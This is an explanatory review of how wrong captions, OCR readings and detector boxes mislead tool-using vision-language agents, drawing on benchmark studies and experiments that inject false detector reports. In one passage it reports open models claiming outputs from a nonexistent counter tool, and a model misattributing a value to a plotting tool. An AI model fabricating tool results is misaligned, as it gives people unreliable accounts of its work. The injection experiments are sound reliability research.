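# How early captioning, text-recognition and detection errors mislead tool-using vision-language models

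## How a vision-language system uses tools, and where an error can enter

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text, so it can answer a question such as how many boats appear in a photograph of a harbour. Such models often handle fine detail poorly, including small print, crowded scenes and exact measurements. Developers therefore connect them to tools, which are separate programs that examine the image and return a result. A captioner describes an image in words. Optical character recognition, or OCR, converts the text in an image into characters. A detector reports whether and where a named object appears, usually by giving the corner coordinates of a rectangle around it, called a bounding box.

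An agent is a model that calls tools in a loop and reads their results before it answers. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) divides each turn of the loop into five operations: the agent takes in an observation, retrieves relevant information from memory, proposes an action, validates it and executes it. The result changes what is available at the next turn. For a question about an image, the context, which is everything the model can read when it produces its next words, consists of the question, the earlier reasoning, every tool output so far and, in some designs, the image itself. Tool outputs have the same status in the context as everything else. Some detectors attach a confidence score to each box, but a caption or an OCR transcript usually arrives as bare text, and a false transcript looks just like a true one. Xu considers it an advantage of this division of labour that intermediate results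 can be inspected before anything depends on them, though this helps only if a person or program does inspect them.

The approach dates from 2023. MM-REACT had ChatGPT call vision tools one after another and read their results as text. VisProg and ViperGPT had a language model write a short program that ran such tools according to a plan. *OpenVLHarness* (Zhou, Yang et al., 2026) points out that these two systems could not revise the plan based on what the tools returned.

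### One question through the loop

*AGENTVISTA* (Su, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes a condensed record of Google's Gemini-3-Pro answering a question about a photograph of beer cans. The model must find which German-brewed beer above 5% alcohol contains the most alcohol per can. It first runs code to crop and enlarge parts of the photograph, and reads the brand names from them. It then searches the web for two of the brands and finds product pages that list both at 7.9%. It crops individual cans to confirm that they are German and of the standard tall size, and another search gives the volume as 500 ml. An image search finds no stronger candidates, and a final web search confirms the percentages. Each can holds 0.079 × 500 = 39.5 ml of alcohol, so the model correctly answers that Steam Brew German Red and Perlenbacher Strong are tied.

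Every step after the first depends on the brand names. If the model had misread one label, the search would have returned accurate figures for a beer that is not in the photograph. The multiplication would have been correct, but the answer would have been wrong, and a product page would have seemed to support it.

In a similar run from the same collection, Gemini-3-Pro had to identify a university basketball arena. It misread an unclear logo on the floor, settled on the wrong university, and then treated generic features such as the roof trusses as confirmation. Additional tool calls added material to the context but did not correct the error, and after 11 calls it named an arena at St. Thomas instead of the one at UNC shown in the photograph.

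### With and without sight of the image

Some systems leave the reasoning to a language model that cannot process images and receives only text that tools produce from them. *Diagnosing Visual Reasoning* (Bi, Sun and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this design with a language model that uses a captioner, OCR and a Python interpreter. In the example, the image is a table of six traffic speeds and densities, and the task is to find the road's capacity under the Greenshields model, which assumes that speed falls linearly as density rises. The captioner describes the image only as a chart about speed and density. OCR extracts the numbers, and Python fits the line.

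With the correct numbers, the fit gives a capacity of about 1,735 vehicles an hour, close to the listed option of 1,734. If OCR misreads one density, 85, as 35, the fit gives about 1,529, and the nearest listed option becomes 1,344. The code still runs without an error, and each step still follows from the one before. The language model has only the OCR output, so it can't check the digits against the original table. It could still notice the error, because the altered row pairs the lowest speed with a middling density, which breaks the pattern of the other five rows. A text-only model can catch an error that conflicts with other text or with what it knows about traffic, but not one that is plausible and that nothing else in the context contradicts.

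In *SeeingEye* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a small vision-language model with OCR and cropping tools writes a structured description of the image, refines it, and passes it to a text-only model that reasons over it. If the reasoner's confidence stays below a set threshold, it can request the missing detail. In the paper's worked example, the question is about an animal in a poster, but the first description mentions only a church building. The vision model divides the image into a grid of sixteen patches, captions the patch with the poster, and adds that it shows a person holding a dove. This arrangement handles omissions well but is less effective against false descriptions, because a description that is complete and plausible but wrong gives the reasoner no reason for low confidence, and so no reason to request more detail.

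Text-only reasoning can still outscore vision-language models. On MMMU, a benchmark of college-level exam questions with images, Zhang and colleagues report 60.8% for their pair of small models and 51.6% for a 32-billion-parameter vision-language model, which is roughly three times the pair's combined size. Bi and colleagues report 68.9%, compared with 58.6% for the vision-language model they started from. Turning off only OCR lowered their score to 62.1%.

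In the other common design, the agent receives the image as well as the tool outputs. Zhou and colleagues built their agent this way, and their detector returns coordinates along with a copy of the image in which the detected regions are marked and numbered. Such an agent can notice a conflict between a box labelled "statue" and the pixels inside it, but it may not check. Zhou and colleagues instruct their agent to verify after every call that the result is informative for the task, but not that it is true.

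A coding agent later revised the instructions over three rounds for one benchmark of road scenes and similar photographs. One of its additions tells the vision-language system to treat detected boxes as candidates and compare each with the original image. The revisions raised the score by 3.7 points, but no test isolates the effect of that addition.

### Five faults

The simplest way for an error to enter is through a wrong tool output, such as a box around the wrong object, a misread digit, or a caption that names something absent from the image. The output puts a false statement into the model's context in the form of evidence.

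When an output is missing, the tool has returned nothing or only part of what is there. An empty list from a detector can mean that the object is absent or that the detector failed to find it, and the list does not show which. Zhou and colleagues instruct their agent to call the tool again with corrected arguments or try another tool rather than guess. Su and colleagues describe a run in which the agent, Gemini-3-Pro, guessed. It had to identify authors from portraits in a bookshop window and compare how long their books had stayed on a best-seller list. OCR only partly recovered the names, and the crops did not make clear which author was which. The agent then compared best-seller runs for authors it had guessed and answered Anthony Doerr instead of Donna Tartt.

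An agent can also omit or contradict accurate, usable tool output in its final answer. In these cases it relies on its tools too little, and any remedy that makes it more sceptical of them may cause more such failures.

Sometimes no tool ran and the model wrote the output itself. *Agent-X* (Ashraf, Saqib and colleagues, 2025) reports this in Yi-VL-6B and DeepSeek-VL, two open vision-language models. Both called an object counter that did not exist in their setting, then listed objects as if the counter had returned them. Neither had been shown a list of tools, though the benchmark's full toolset does include an object counter. In a related example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B claimed that a plotting tool, which can only draw charts, had read an average height of 35 from a line in an existing chart. The reference answer was 30. Under the prompt printed with that example, the model has to write each tool's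 output in its reply, which more or less encourages it to make the output up. Systems that run the tool in a separate program and insert the real result prevent this, though the model can still misreport that result.

Of these faults, a visible tool failure is the least likely to mislead the model. The tool returns an error message, rejects the request, or produces plainly unusable output. In an example from Su and colleagues, Gemini-3-Pro's code split a photo of a 35-piece jigsaw into only 24 regions. The missing pieces were visible to the agent, which could not rebuild the picture and failed the task, but no false statement about the image entered the context. Malformed requests are also visible failures, because the program that receives them can reject them immediately. They were common in the models of 2024 and 2025. Ashraf and colleagues attribute 26.4% of GPT-4o's errors and 44.5%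 of Gemini-1.5-Pro's to tool arguments in an invalid format.

### A simple model of propagation

A wrong output does harm only if several things happen in sequence, and a short formula keeps them apart:

P(tool-caused wrong answer) = P(output is wrong) × P(agent accepts it, given that it is wrong) × P(it decides the answer, given that the agent accepted it)

A false output "decides the answer" when the final answer depends on it and no later step corrects the error. In the traffic example, a wrong word in the caption would not have changed the answer, because the fit used only the numbers.

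Suppose, for illustration, that a detector errs on 100 of 1,000 questions, the agent accepts 60 of those errors, and 30 of the accepted errors make the final answer wrong. The detector's errors then spoil 3% of all answers. Halving either the detector's error rate or the share of errors the agent accepts would alone reduce the 30 wrong answers to 15, so better checking can help as much as a better tool. The risk grows with the number of tool calls. If a task makes five independent calls, each with a 3% chance of spoiling the answer, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%.

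The acceptance rate has to be measured on cases where the tool was wrong. Suppose half the images are clear and half are blurred. On clear images, the detector errs 2% of the time and the agent would accept 20% of its errors; on blurred ones, the figures are 18% and 80%. Accepted errors then occur on 7.4% of images. Multiplying the average error rate (10%) by the average acceptance rate (50%) gives only 5%, because it ignores that the detector errs most on the images where the agent is least able to check it. This is one reason researchers often inject errors. They place a false statement in the context, which fixes the probability of a wrong output at one, and then measure what the model does with it.

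A text-only reasoner should have an acceptance rate close to one whenever the false text is plausible. An agent that sees the image can, in principle, have a lower rate. An agent can also use another tool to correct an error. In one of the counting runs that Zhou and colleagues print, the agent sent the detector two differently worded queries and reconciled the two sets of regions in code, which corrected an undercount.

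### How common perception faults are

Several groups have sorted the failures of recent agents by cause, and visual errors are prominent in all of their counts, though the groups counted quite different things. Su and colleagues tested 14 models on 209 tasks built around cluttered real photographs and screenshots. The best model, Gemini-3-Pro, solved 27.3%. For four of the models, they had Gemini-3-Flash read every failed run and assign an error type. Visual misidentification, which covers misread labels, confused components, overlooked indicators and miscounts, was the largest category for all four, ahead of invented facts. The agents often enlarged the right region and still failed because the image was blurred or the cue was subtle. But their tools were web search, image search, page visits and code, with no captioner or detector, so the category largely reflects the models' own misreadings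 and is poor evidence of how often perception tools err.

Ashraf and colleagues labelled errors with scripts that checked the format to find malformed output and matched keywords against the reference answer to find visual mistakes. By this crude measure, misread visual content made up 18.5% of GPT-4o's errors and 34.3% of Gemini-1.5-Pro's, but only 8.5% of the newer Gemini-2.5-Pro's.

Bi and colleagues offer the most direct evidence that tools can reduce perception errors. They analysed 100 incorrect responses from their baseline and their tool-using system. For the baseline, they put errors in reading text at 38%, spatial errors at 22% and mathematical errors at 19%. With the tools, the figures were 19%, 15% and 13%. These figures are hard to interpret beyond their direction, because Bi and colleagues do not state who assigned the labels or whether the 100 responses were a total or a number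 for each system. The second set of figures also adds up to only 47%, and they do not explain the remainder.

The most detailed breakdown of failures comes from Zhou and colleagues, who ran the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B with nine tools on 22 benchmarks. They then used a second vision-language model, Kimi K3, to assign one primary cause to each of 9,893 failed runs, given the question, the images, the correct answer and the full record of the run. Human annotators labelled 100 of the same failures, and their labels matched the model's on 92%. The table gives each cause's share of failures, averaged over the benchmarks in each group.

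| Type of task | Tool output wrong or missing | Needed tool not called | Correct output unusable or ignored | Reasoning error | Faulty question or reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and locating objects | 75% | 9% | 3% | 5% | 8% |
| Search and research | 16% | 49% | 3% | 24% | 8% |
| General questions and hallucination tests | 12% | 37% | 8% | 39% | 5% |
| Spatial reasoning | 6% | 49% | 5% | 40% | 0% |

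Tool errors are the main cause of failure in counting and locating tasks, where the detector misses some objects and merges others in images with more than 25. In other tasks, the agent more often failed to call a tool it needed or reasoned badly from adequate evidence. When benchmarks are weighted by their number of failures, wrong or missing tool outputs, which share one label, account for roughly 29% of all failures, and roughly 11% if counting and locating tasks are excluded. Kimi K3 was also given the correct answer when it judged the tools, and was instructed to treat three boxes as wrong if the answer implied five objects.

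None of these shares measures the acceptance rate, because runs in which the agent caught a tool's error tended to end in correct answers, and those runs never reached the critic. The shares also don't show that tools do harm on balance. Across all 22 benchmarks, the tools and the memory system around them raised Qwen3-VL-8B's average score from 34.2 to 45.4. But on the open-ended version of FREAK, a set of questions about images that defy common sense, the same model's score fell from 44.7 without tools to 37.1 with them. GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model given the same tools, improved on those questions from 63.2 to 73.3.

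## A bush detected as a statue and accepted without a check

Counts of failed runs leave out the cases in which an agent caught a tool's mistake. In *VisTRA*, Sugiyama, Koga and Nishijima (2025) labelled each step of an agent's reasoning in both successful and failed runs, including whether the agent checked a tool's output before using it. In their worked example, the agent has to decide whether a green statue is to the left or the right of a white one in a high-resolution photograph. The white statue is at the centre, and the green one is very small and at the left edge.

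In its first turn, the agent asked an object detector for both statues, and the detector marked only the white one. In its second turn, the agent noted that the green statue was missing and ran a sliding-window search for it. This search cuts the image into overlapping patches and runs the detector on each. In patch 9, the detector mistook a bush for the green statue. In its third turn, the agent wrote that the green statue was visible in patch 9, to the right of the white one, and answered "right", but the correct answer is "left".

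The agent responded well to the missing detection by trying a tool better suited to small objects. But nothing prompted it to check the false detection, because the detector returned a box with the right label, just as it would have after a successful search.

### The tools in the statue run

The tools come from *Visual Sketchpad* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2024), a framework in which a vision-language model writes short Python programs that call vision tools and then receives the resulting images. Besides the detector and the sliding-window search, the framework includes a zoom tool and a segmentation tool, which colours and numbers the regions of an image. The search window is a third of the image's width and height and moves in steps of two ninths of each, which gives 16 windows (4 × 4). The model receives only the windows in which the detector found something.

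This design finds more small objects, but it also gives the detector 16 chances to report an object that isn't there. If the detector wrongly reported a green statue in 2% of patches without one, and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one false report would be 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or about 28%. The errors would not be independent, though, because overlapping patches share content. The patch number in the statue run may also have been a warning. In the example that Hu and colleagues print, the agent numbers only the patches that the tool returns. If the statue run did the same, the detector had reported a green statue in at least nine patches. A very small object fits inside at most four patches, so most of those reports must have been false.

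Hu and colleagues anticipated such errors. In the description of the detector that the agent reads before it starts, they warned that the detector may miss objects or detect them wrongly, and told the agent to "use the output as a reference, not as a ground truth". They also argued that an agent that sees the boxes can in principle notice a detector's mistake and change its plan. In the statue run, the agent could see the patch with the bush but did not notice the mistake. Even so, the tools raised GPT-4o's score on the benchmark that contains the statue question from 66.0% to 80.3%.

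### Turning a run into tags

Sugiyama and colleagues drew a flowchart of the decisions an agent makes when using tools, numbered the decision points and gave each possible choice a letter. The table lists the eight tags for the statue run in order.

| Tag | Meaning | In the statue run |
|---|---|---|
| 1:Y | The agent decides to use a tool | It wants to locate both statues |
| 2:D | It calls the detector | It asks for a green and a white statue |
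| 3:PR | It sees part of what it needs and retries | It has only the white statue |
| 1:Y | It decides to use a tool again | It wants to find the green statue |
| 2:S | It calls the sliding-window search | It searches for a green statue |
| 3:AY | It takes all targets as found and goes on | It treats the bush as the green statue |
| 4:N | It does not verify the result | It does not examine the box |
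| 7:F | Its answer is false | It answers "right" |

Points 5 and 6 do not appear because they describe how an agent verifies a result, either by its own reasoning or with another tool, usually the zoom, and this agent did no check. The tag 3:AY records only that the agent believed it had found everything. The annotators deliberately did not judge whether the tool was right.

From these sequences, Sugiyama and colleagues define four behaviours:

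- **Verified acceptance:** the agent takes all targets as found and then verifies the result (3:AY followed by 4:Y).
- **Direct acceptance:** the agent reaches an answer without any such verification.
- **Cyclic loop:** the agent uses the same tool more than once at point 2.
- **Re-planning:** the agent uses a different tool each time it returns to point 2.

A run can fall under more than one heading. The statue run counts as both direct acceptance and re-planning, the latter because the agent switched from the detector to the sliding-window search. Runs with neither a loop nor a change of tool count as straight. The definition of a cyclic loop does not depend on what the agent asks the tool to do, so it would also cover Zhou and colleagues' successful counting run, which used two differently worded queries.

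### The test set and the labels

The questions come from V\* Bench, introduced in *V\** (Wu and Xie, 2023) to test whether models can find small details in large, crowded images. Many vision-language models at the time shrank every image to 224 or 336 pixels a side, which could erase small objects. The original benchmark has 191 images that average 2,246 × 1,582 pixels. In 115 of the questions, the model must identify an attribute such as colour or material. In the other 76, it must compare the positions of two objects, so a mistake about either object can reverse the answer. Humans scored 99.0%, random guessing would score 36.0%, and GPT-4V scored 55.0%. MM-REACT and VisProg, which relied on tools, each scored only 41.4%. Wu and Xie warned that such systems lose visual information when they translate it into text, and that errors from imperfect tools cascade.

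Sugiyama and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.5-preview and a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o. They had fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 10 V* Bench examples in which they had corrected errors of direct acceptance by hand. The test covered 238 questions rather than the original 191, probably because the released files (*vstar_bench* on Hugging Face) contain two more folders, one for text recognition and one for questions that were hard for GPT-4V.

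Two annotators developed the labels on 40 runs. At first they agreed on only 20. After settling questions such as what counts as partial detection, they agreed on 39, and after another round of discussion, on all 40. Labelling 20 runs by hand took about three hours, so the researchers had GPT-4o label the rest. Over 14 versions of the prompt, the share of the 40 runs on which GPT-4o's labels matched the human ones rose from 45% to 82%. That figure may overstate GPT-4o's accuracy, because the researchers refined the prompt on the same runs. Almost one run in five still had a mismatch, although a wrong label does not always change which behaviour a run falls under.

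### Accuracy by model and behaviour

The table gives the share of correct answers for each model, overall and by behaviour. The breakdown by behaviour covers 226 runs for GPT-4o and 238 for the others.

| Model | All runs | Share with direct acceptance | Correct after direct acceptance | Correct after verified acceptance | Correct on straight runs | Correct after re-planning | Correct after a cyclic loop |
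|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.1% | 38.5% | 70.1% | 86.3% | 85.1% | 71.7% | 1 of 5 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 85.3% | 35.3% | 78.6% | 89.6% | 92.4% | 82.5% | 5 of 14 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 74.4% | 37.4% | 65.2% | 79.9% | 82.9% | 64.3% | 10 of 24 |
| GPT-4.5-preview | 85.3% | 50.0% | 80.7% | 89.9% | 89.9% | 72.4% | 0 of 1 |

All four models were less accurate after direct acceptance, by between 9.2 and 16.2 points. For GPT-4.5-preview, which accepted directly in exactly half its runs, the gap amounts to 96 correct answers out of 119 compared with 107 out of 119. (In their text, Sugiyama and colleagues give direct-acceptance rates of 45.0% for this model and 32.8% for the fine-tuned one, but only the rates in the table are consistent with the accuracies.)

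The relationship does not hold between models. GPT-4.5-preview accepted tool results directly most often and tied for the highest accuracy, while GPT-4o-mini accepted them directly about as often as GPT-4o and was the least accurate. Sugiyama and colleagues had expected a clearer link and concluded that a model's general ability matters more than how often it verifies them.

### Does skipping the check cause the errors?

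Accepting the detection without a check very probably caused the wrong answer in the statue run, since a close look at the box should have revealed a bush. The averages are much weaker evidence that direct acceptance causes wrong answers, because harder images could cause both.

Suppose an agent answers 95% of questions correctly on 100 easy images and 60% on 100 hard ones, whether or not it checks. It skips the check on 20 of the easy images and 60 of the hard ones. It is right in 55 of the 80 unchecked runs (69%) and 100 of the 120 checked runs (83%). This gap of about 15 points is similar to the one for GPT-4o, but here it arises only because the agent checks easy images more often.

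The definitions make this kind of confounding likely. A run counts as verified only if the agent at some point believed that its tools had found every target. If the tools never found one of the objects and the agent eventually guessed, the run counts as direct acceptance, although there was no complete result to accept. In one of the common sequences in the study, the agent finds only some of the targets, verifies them with the zoom and then answers. This also counts as direct acceptance, because the check did not follow a complete detection.

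The results for re-planning also suggest that difficulty matters. Every model did worse after re-planning than on straight runs, by between 10 and 19 points. Agents probably switched tools after a failed search because the object was hard to find, and that difficulty, rather than the switch, probably lowered their accuracy. In some cases the bias could also go in the opposite direction, since an agent that checks mainly when it is unsure would make checking look less useful than it is.

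These figures also don't give the acceptance rate for wrong outputs, because Sugiyama and colleagues did not measure whether the tools were right, a limitation they acknowledge. GPT-4o answered correctly in 70.1% of its runs with direct acceptance, so in many of them the tool had presumably found the right object and a check would have changed nothing. To measure the effect of a wrong output, researchers need to show the agent the same image with and without it, as experiments with injected detector reports do.

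Fine-tuning is the closest the study comes to an intervention. Accuracy rose from 80.1% to 85.3%, but direct acceptance fell by only 3.2 points. If those runs had moved from GPT-4o's accuracy after direct acceptance to its accuracy after verification, overall accuracy would have risen by about half a point, so most of the improvement came from better answers both in runs that accepted results directly and in runs that verified them. A change of tools may be part of the reason. GPT-4o's second most common sequence had been to segment the image, accept the result directly and answer, although Hu and colleagues' instructions say not to use segmentation to search for objects. That sequence disappeared after fine-tuning. Sugiyama and colleagues don't say whether they kept the 10 training examples out of the test. If they didn't, those examples could account for up to 4.2 points of the gain.

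### Repeated checks that add nothing

GPT-4o-mini, the weakest model, got into a cyclic loop in 24 runs and answered 10 of them correctly. GPT-4.5-preview looped once. Across all four models, 16 of 44 such runs (36%) ended in a correct answer, which is about what guessing would achieve on the original V* Bench. Some of these images were probably just hard, but repetition also often fails because a detector given the same image and query will normally return the same boxes. A second call adds information only if the agent changes the region, the wording or the tool. Stronger models also looped, and fine-tuning raised GPT-4o's count from 5 to 14, an increase that Sugiyama and colleagues attribute to over-fixation on certain patterns.

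All these models are now out of date. *Learning to Persist in Visual Search* (Sarch, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports V* Bench scores of 92.1% for Anthropic's Sonnet 5 with a zoom tool and 89.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B with tools. The researchers also labelled the behaviour of three versions of Qwen3-VL-8B on VisualProbe, a harder set of visual searches. These agents had only a zoom tool, so direct acceptance here means trusting a first reading of the image rather than a detector's label. The original model did this in 8.4% of runs. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, doubled the rate to 16.8%, yet accuracy rose from 51.7% to 62.7%. A training method that makes the model continue searching after a wrong answer cut the rate to 1.0% and raised accuracy to 70.3%.

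Making more tool calls did not by itself improve accuracy. When Sarch and colleagues forced the conventionally trained model to use every available call, its accuracy was 62.3%, compared with 62.7% when it could stop by itself. The model trained to persist also wasted many calls, returning to a region without gaining new information in 63.2% of its runs, compared with 5.1% for the original model. But it also sought a distinct view to confirm its reading in 25.1% of runs, compared with 1.0% for the original model.

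A zoom is of little use if it misses the object. In *ViRA* (2026), an open model with nine billion parameters zoomed in on 97.1% of images, but its last zoom covered the relevant object in only 64.8%. Other agents zoomed up to six times without covering it. Wasted zooms can be rare, however. *ZoomLynx* (2026) reports that, across four models, the last zoom repeated an earlier view or added no visual evidence in 2.1% to 9.2% of runs with at least two zooms. Those agents were limited to three calls per question, which left little room for repetition. Measuring what a well-aimed zoom adds requires comparing answers with and without the crop.

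## A detector that reports a visible object as absent

In the statue run, the detector reported an object that wasn't there. Detectors can also report nothing when an object is in plain view. *MissingBench-Verified* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested three detectors on 452 photographs, each showing the part the detector was told to find, such as a front wheel or a handle. At their default settings, Grounding DINO missed the part in 10.0% of the photographs, OWLv2 in 14.2% and YOLOE in 83.4%.

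An agent that also receives the image could overrule such a report. In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does. Their study includes a controlled test that injects false reports, an analysis of a working agent's ordinary tool calls, and a small classifier that blocks some calls before they run.

### The injected report

The controlled test uses photographs from Visual Genome, a public collection in which annotators marked and named the objects. Liu and colleagues picked common objects that the annotations show are present and asked Qwen3-VL-30B, an open vision-language model, whether each object was visible. In place of a detector's output, they gave the model a text message stating either that the detector had found the object with high confidence or that it had found no such object. No detector ran, so the two conditions differed only in the message.

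They recorded the probability that the model's first word would be "yes", so the model could not reason before answering. They then repeated the test with an added instruction to distrust tool outputs that contradict the visual evidence. The table gives the average probability of "yes", which was always the correct answer.

| Instruction to the model | After a correct report | After a false report |
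|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.993 | 0.142 |
| Distrust tools that contradict the image | 0.991 | 0.461 |

With the standard instruction, one false message reversed the answer on most images, since an average of 0.142 is possible only if "yes" was the less likely answer on at least 71% of them. The 0.461 is harder to interpret because the model might have been undecided on every image, or nearly certain that the object was present in about half of them and absent from the rest.

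The question asks about the injected report's claim, so the model answers wrongly whenever it accepts the error. The acceptance rate is therefore the only one of the three factors in the propagation formula left to measure, and it was very high for this model.

Some loss of confidence would be reasonable, since a negative report is evidence. Bayes' rule gives the right amount:

odds after the report = odds before it × P(no detection, given that the object is present) ÷ P(no detection, given that it is absent)

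Suppose the model would assign the object a 95% probability from the image alone, or odds of 19 to 1. To justify lowering that to 14.2%, or odds of about 1 to 6, the detector would have to report nothing about 115 times as often when the object is absent as when it is present. Even a detector that never reported an absent object would have to miss fewer than 1 in 100 visible ones. Real detectors can be far less informative. When Luo and colleagues edited the part out of each photograph, Grounding DINO found nothing in 10.8% of the edited versions, barely more often than in the originals. Its negative report should lower a 95% probability by less than half a percentage point. Whole objects are probably easier to detect than parts, but the model had no information about the detector's record, and it treated the report as nearly conclusive.

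The test has no condition in which the report is missing or uninformative, so the correct report may account for part of the 0.993. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (Lyu, Shi and Wang, 2026) included such a control in a test that placed a sentence at the start of a model's written reasoning. The test used questions about everyday photographs that Qwen3-VL-30B otherwise answered correctly. The model was right 92.0% of the time after a sentence with no factual content and 64.7% of the time after a false statement about the object. This drop in accuracy was much smaller than in the detector test, possibly because the model could reason about the image before it answered.

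### Telling the model to distrust its tools

The instruction to distrust contradictory tools restored much of the model's lost belief that the object was present, and did almost no harm when the report was correct. But every object in the test was present, so a model that ignored all negative reports would have scored perfectly. The test therefore can't show whether the instruction also makes a model reject negative reports that are true.

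Luo and colleagues edited parts out of photographs and asked nine models released in 2026, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, whether the removed part was visible. Without a detector report, the models correctly answered "not visible" on 50.6% of the images on average. A simulated report that the detector had not found the part raised this to 57.7% when it came before the question, and to 66.1% when it came after the model's first answer with a request to reconsider. Depending on the model, between 44% and 85% of the initial errors remained after that request.

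So these nine models mostly kept a false belief despite a true report, whereas Qwen3-VL-30B gave up a true belief because of a false report. The setups also differ in other ways. The nine models had to write a short justification before they answered, and the missing parts were essential to the object, such as the handlebar of a bicycle, so the models had strong reason to expect them. An instruction to distrust detectors would probably have made the results on these images worse. A fair test of that instruction would need true and false reports on both present and absent objects, and no single experiment here covers all of these cases.

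Other tests of similar instructions gave mixed results. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) warned models that a tool could be wrong and asked them to verify its output. When GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step with a calculator that returned false results, the warning raised its accuracy from 46% to 81%. In another test, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro had to accept or reject each output of an object detector in a simulated household. The same kind of warning changed their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, by at most one point. A model can check a calculator by redoing the sum, but its ability to check a detector is limited by how well it perceives the image.

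The cue can also cause false alarms. Lyu and colleagues added to the model's reasoning a sentence proposing a check against the image. On everyday photographs, this raised Qwen3-VL-30B's recovery from false statements by 8.6 points, and the model kept 98.9% of its correct answers when the statement was true. On charts, the cue lowered recovery by 14.5 points for the related model Qwen3.6-35B, which also lost about a fifth of its correct answers when the statement was true.

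### A forced answer before and after each call

Injected reports show what a false output can do, but not how often ordinary calls help or harm. To measure this, Liu and colleagues ran Qwen3-VL-30B as an agent that alternates written reasoning with tool calls. It had OCR, two forms of object detection, segmentation, cropping and depth estimation. On 6,348 questions from five benchmarks, including V\* Bench, the agent made 15,782 calls that the researchers could label.

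Immediately before and after each call, they used a forced-answer probe, asking the model for its best answer so far and allowing only a single option letter in reply. They took the most probable letter as the model's current answer. A call is helpful if it changes that answer from wrong to right and harmful if it changes it from right to wrong. They used the probe only to take measurements and to label data for the classifier.

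Of the nearly 16,000 calls, 11.8% (about 1,860) were helpful, correcting a wrong answer, and 9.9% (about 1,560) were harmful, replacing a right answer with a wrong one. The other 78.3% did not change whether the answer was right. The net gain was about 300 right answers at the time of measurement.

Some of the calls that left the answer unchanged may still have been useful. If a question asks which of two objects is closer, the first measurement can be essential without changing the answer. The probe also misses changes in confidence that do not change the preferred letter. The model may have misread a correct output, so a harmful flip does not prove that the tool was wrong.

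Other agents show a similar balance between answers gained and lost when they can use tools. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents that write code to process images, with and without instructions forbidding tools. Of the questions on which DeepEyesV2 called a tool, it answered 9.3% correctly only with tools and 9.4% correctly only without them. For Thyme, the shares were 4.5% and 4.0%. In one run, an agent asked to name the material of a glove in a photograph of street food wrote code that only reloaded and displayed the original picture, so the call added no visual evidence.

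An even balance of this kind can arise without any informative tool. If new text in the context disturbs answers at random, some right answers become wrong and some wrong ones become right. The raw percentages also hide how likely a call is to damage an answer that was right to begin with. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, separate these quantities for agents with a crop-and-zoom tool:

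call harm = P(right without the tool) × P(tool called, given right) × P(wrong after the call, given right and called)

Call gain is defined the same way, but for questions that the model gets wrong without the tool. Ma and colleagues found that the harm shrank during training, while the tool's ability to correct wrong answers improved little.

Liu and colleagues give only the shares of all calls, not how often the model was right beforehand. If it was right before 60% of calls, for example, the calls spoiled 16.5% of its right answers (9.9 ÷ 60) and corrected 29.5% of its wrong ones (11.8 ÷ 40). A wrong answer would then have been much more likely to be corrected than a right one to be spoiled, even though the two shares of all calls are close.

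### When the tool was wrong and the model was right

To connect the harmful flips to tool errors, Liu and colleagues sampled 1,000 tool calls and had a vision-language model judge each output against the image. The judge model classified 802 of the outputs as verifiable. In 309 of these cases, the tool's output was wrong and the tool-using model had answered correctly before the call. Its answer after the call was wrong in 43 of the 309 (13.9%).

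This is far below the collapse in the controlled test, partly because every injected report there concerned the object in the question and directly contradicted the right answer. An error in an ordinary run may do neither. For example, if the detector misses a chair and the question is about a lamp, the error is harmless. Ordinary outputs also give the model more to check, because it sees Grounding DINO's boxes drawn on the image, whereas the injected message was only text.

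The measures also differ, because the controlled test tracks a probability while the probe records only a change in the preferred letter. If the probability of the right letter falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and the rest is spread over three other letters, the model has lost much of its confidence but the probe records no harm.

Liu and colleagues also do not report how often a right answer became wrong after a *correct* tool output, so the 13.9% has no baseline. If the baseline were 3%, wrong outputs would account for most of the 43 flips, but if it were 12%, most of the flips would probably have happened anyway.

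These data do not show that wrong outputs did more harm than outputs in general. After wrong outputs, the model lost 13.9% of the answers it previously had right. Across all calls, 9.9% were harmful, which would also amount to 13.9% of its right answers if the model was right before 71% of calls. Wrong outputs would be more damaging than the average call only if the model was right more often than that. Its final accuracy was 70.8%, and its accuracy partway through the runs was probably somewhat lower. The comparison is rough because the sample of 1,000 calls may not match the full set closely.

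A missing baseline can change the conclusion. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) injected faults into the tools of text-only agents and compared the final state of each task with that of a fault-free run. A plausible wrong value had no clear effect on the final state, which matched in 60.4% of runs, compared with 63.3% between two fault-free runs. Without the second figure, the fault might seem to have spoiled about 40% of runs. Qwen3-VL-30B ran without random sampling, which removes one source of variation, but any added text can still shift an answer.

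When Liu and colleagues ran the automatic annotator a second time, its labels changed for 35% of the tool calls, on whether the output was verifiable, whether it was correct, or both. The labels determine which 309 cases are counted, but they do not affect the answers before and after each call. If some of those 309 outputs were actually correct, and correct outputs do less harm, the true rate after wrong outputs is higher than 13.9%.

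The annotator may also have been strict. It marked at least 309 of the 802 verifiable outputs (39%) as wrong, and some of those errors may have been too small to matter for the question. Liu and colleagues treat the 13.9% as a rough estimate. With 309 cases, sampling error alone gives a range of about 10% to 18%.

### Deciding before the call

A model may fail to discount a false output once it is in the context, so Liu and colleagues use a classifier, also called ToolGate, that decides whether to run each call the agent proposes. If it predicts that the call is worth running, the tool runs as usual. Otherwise, the agent receives a fixed message that the call was skipped, and continues.

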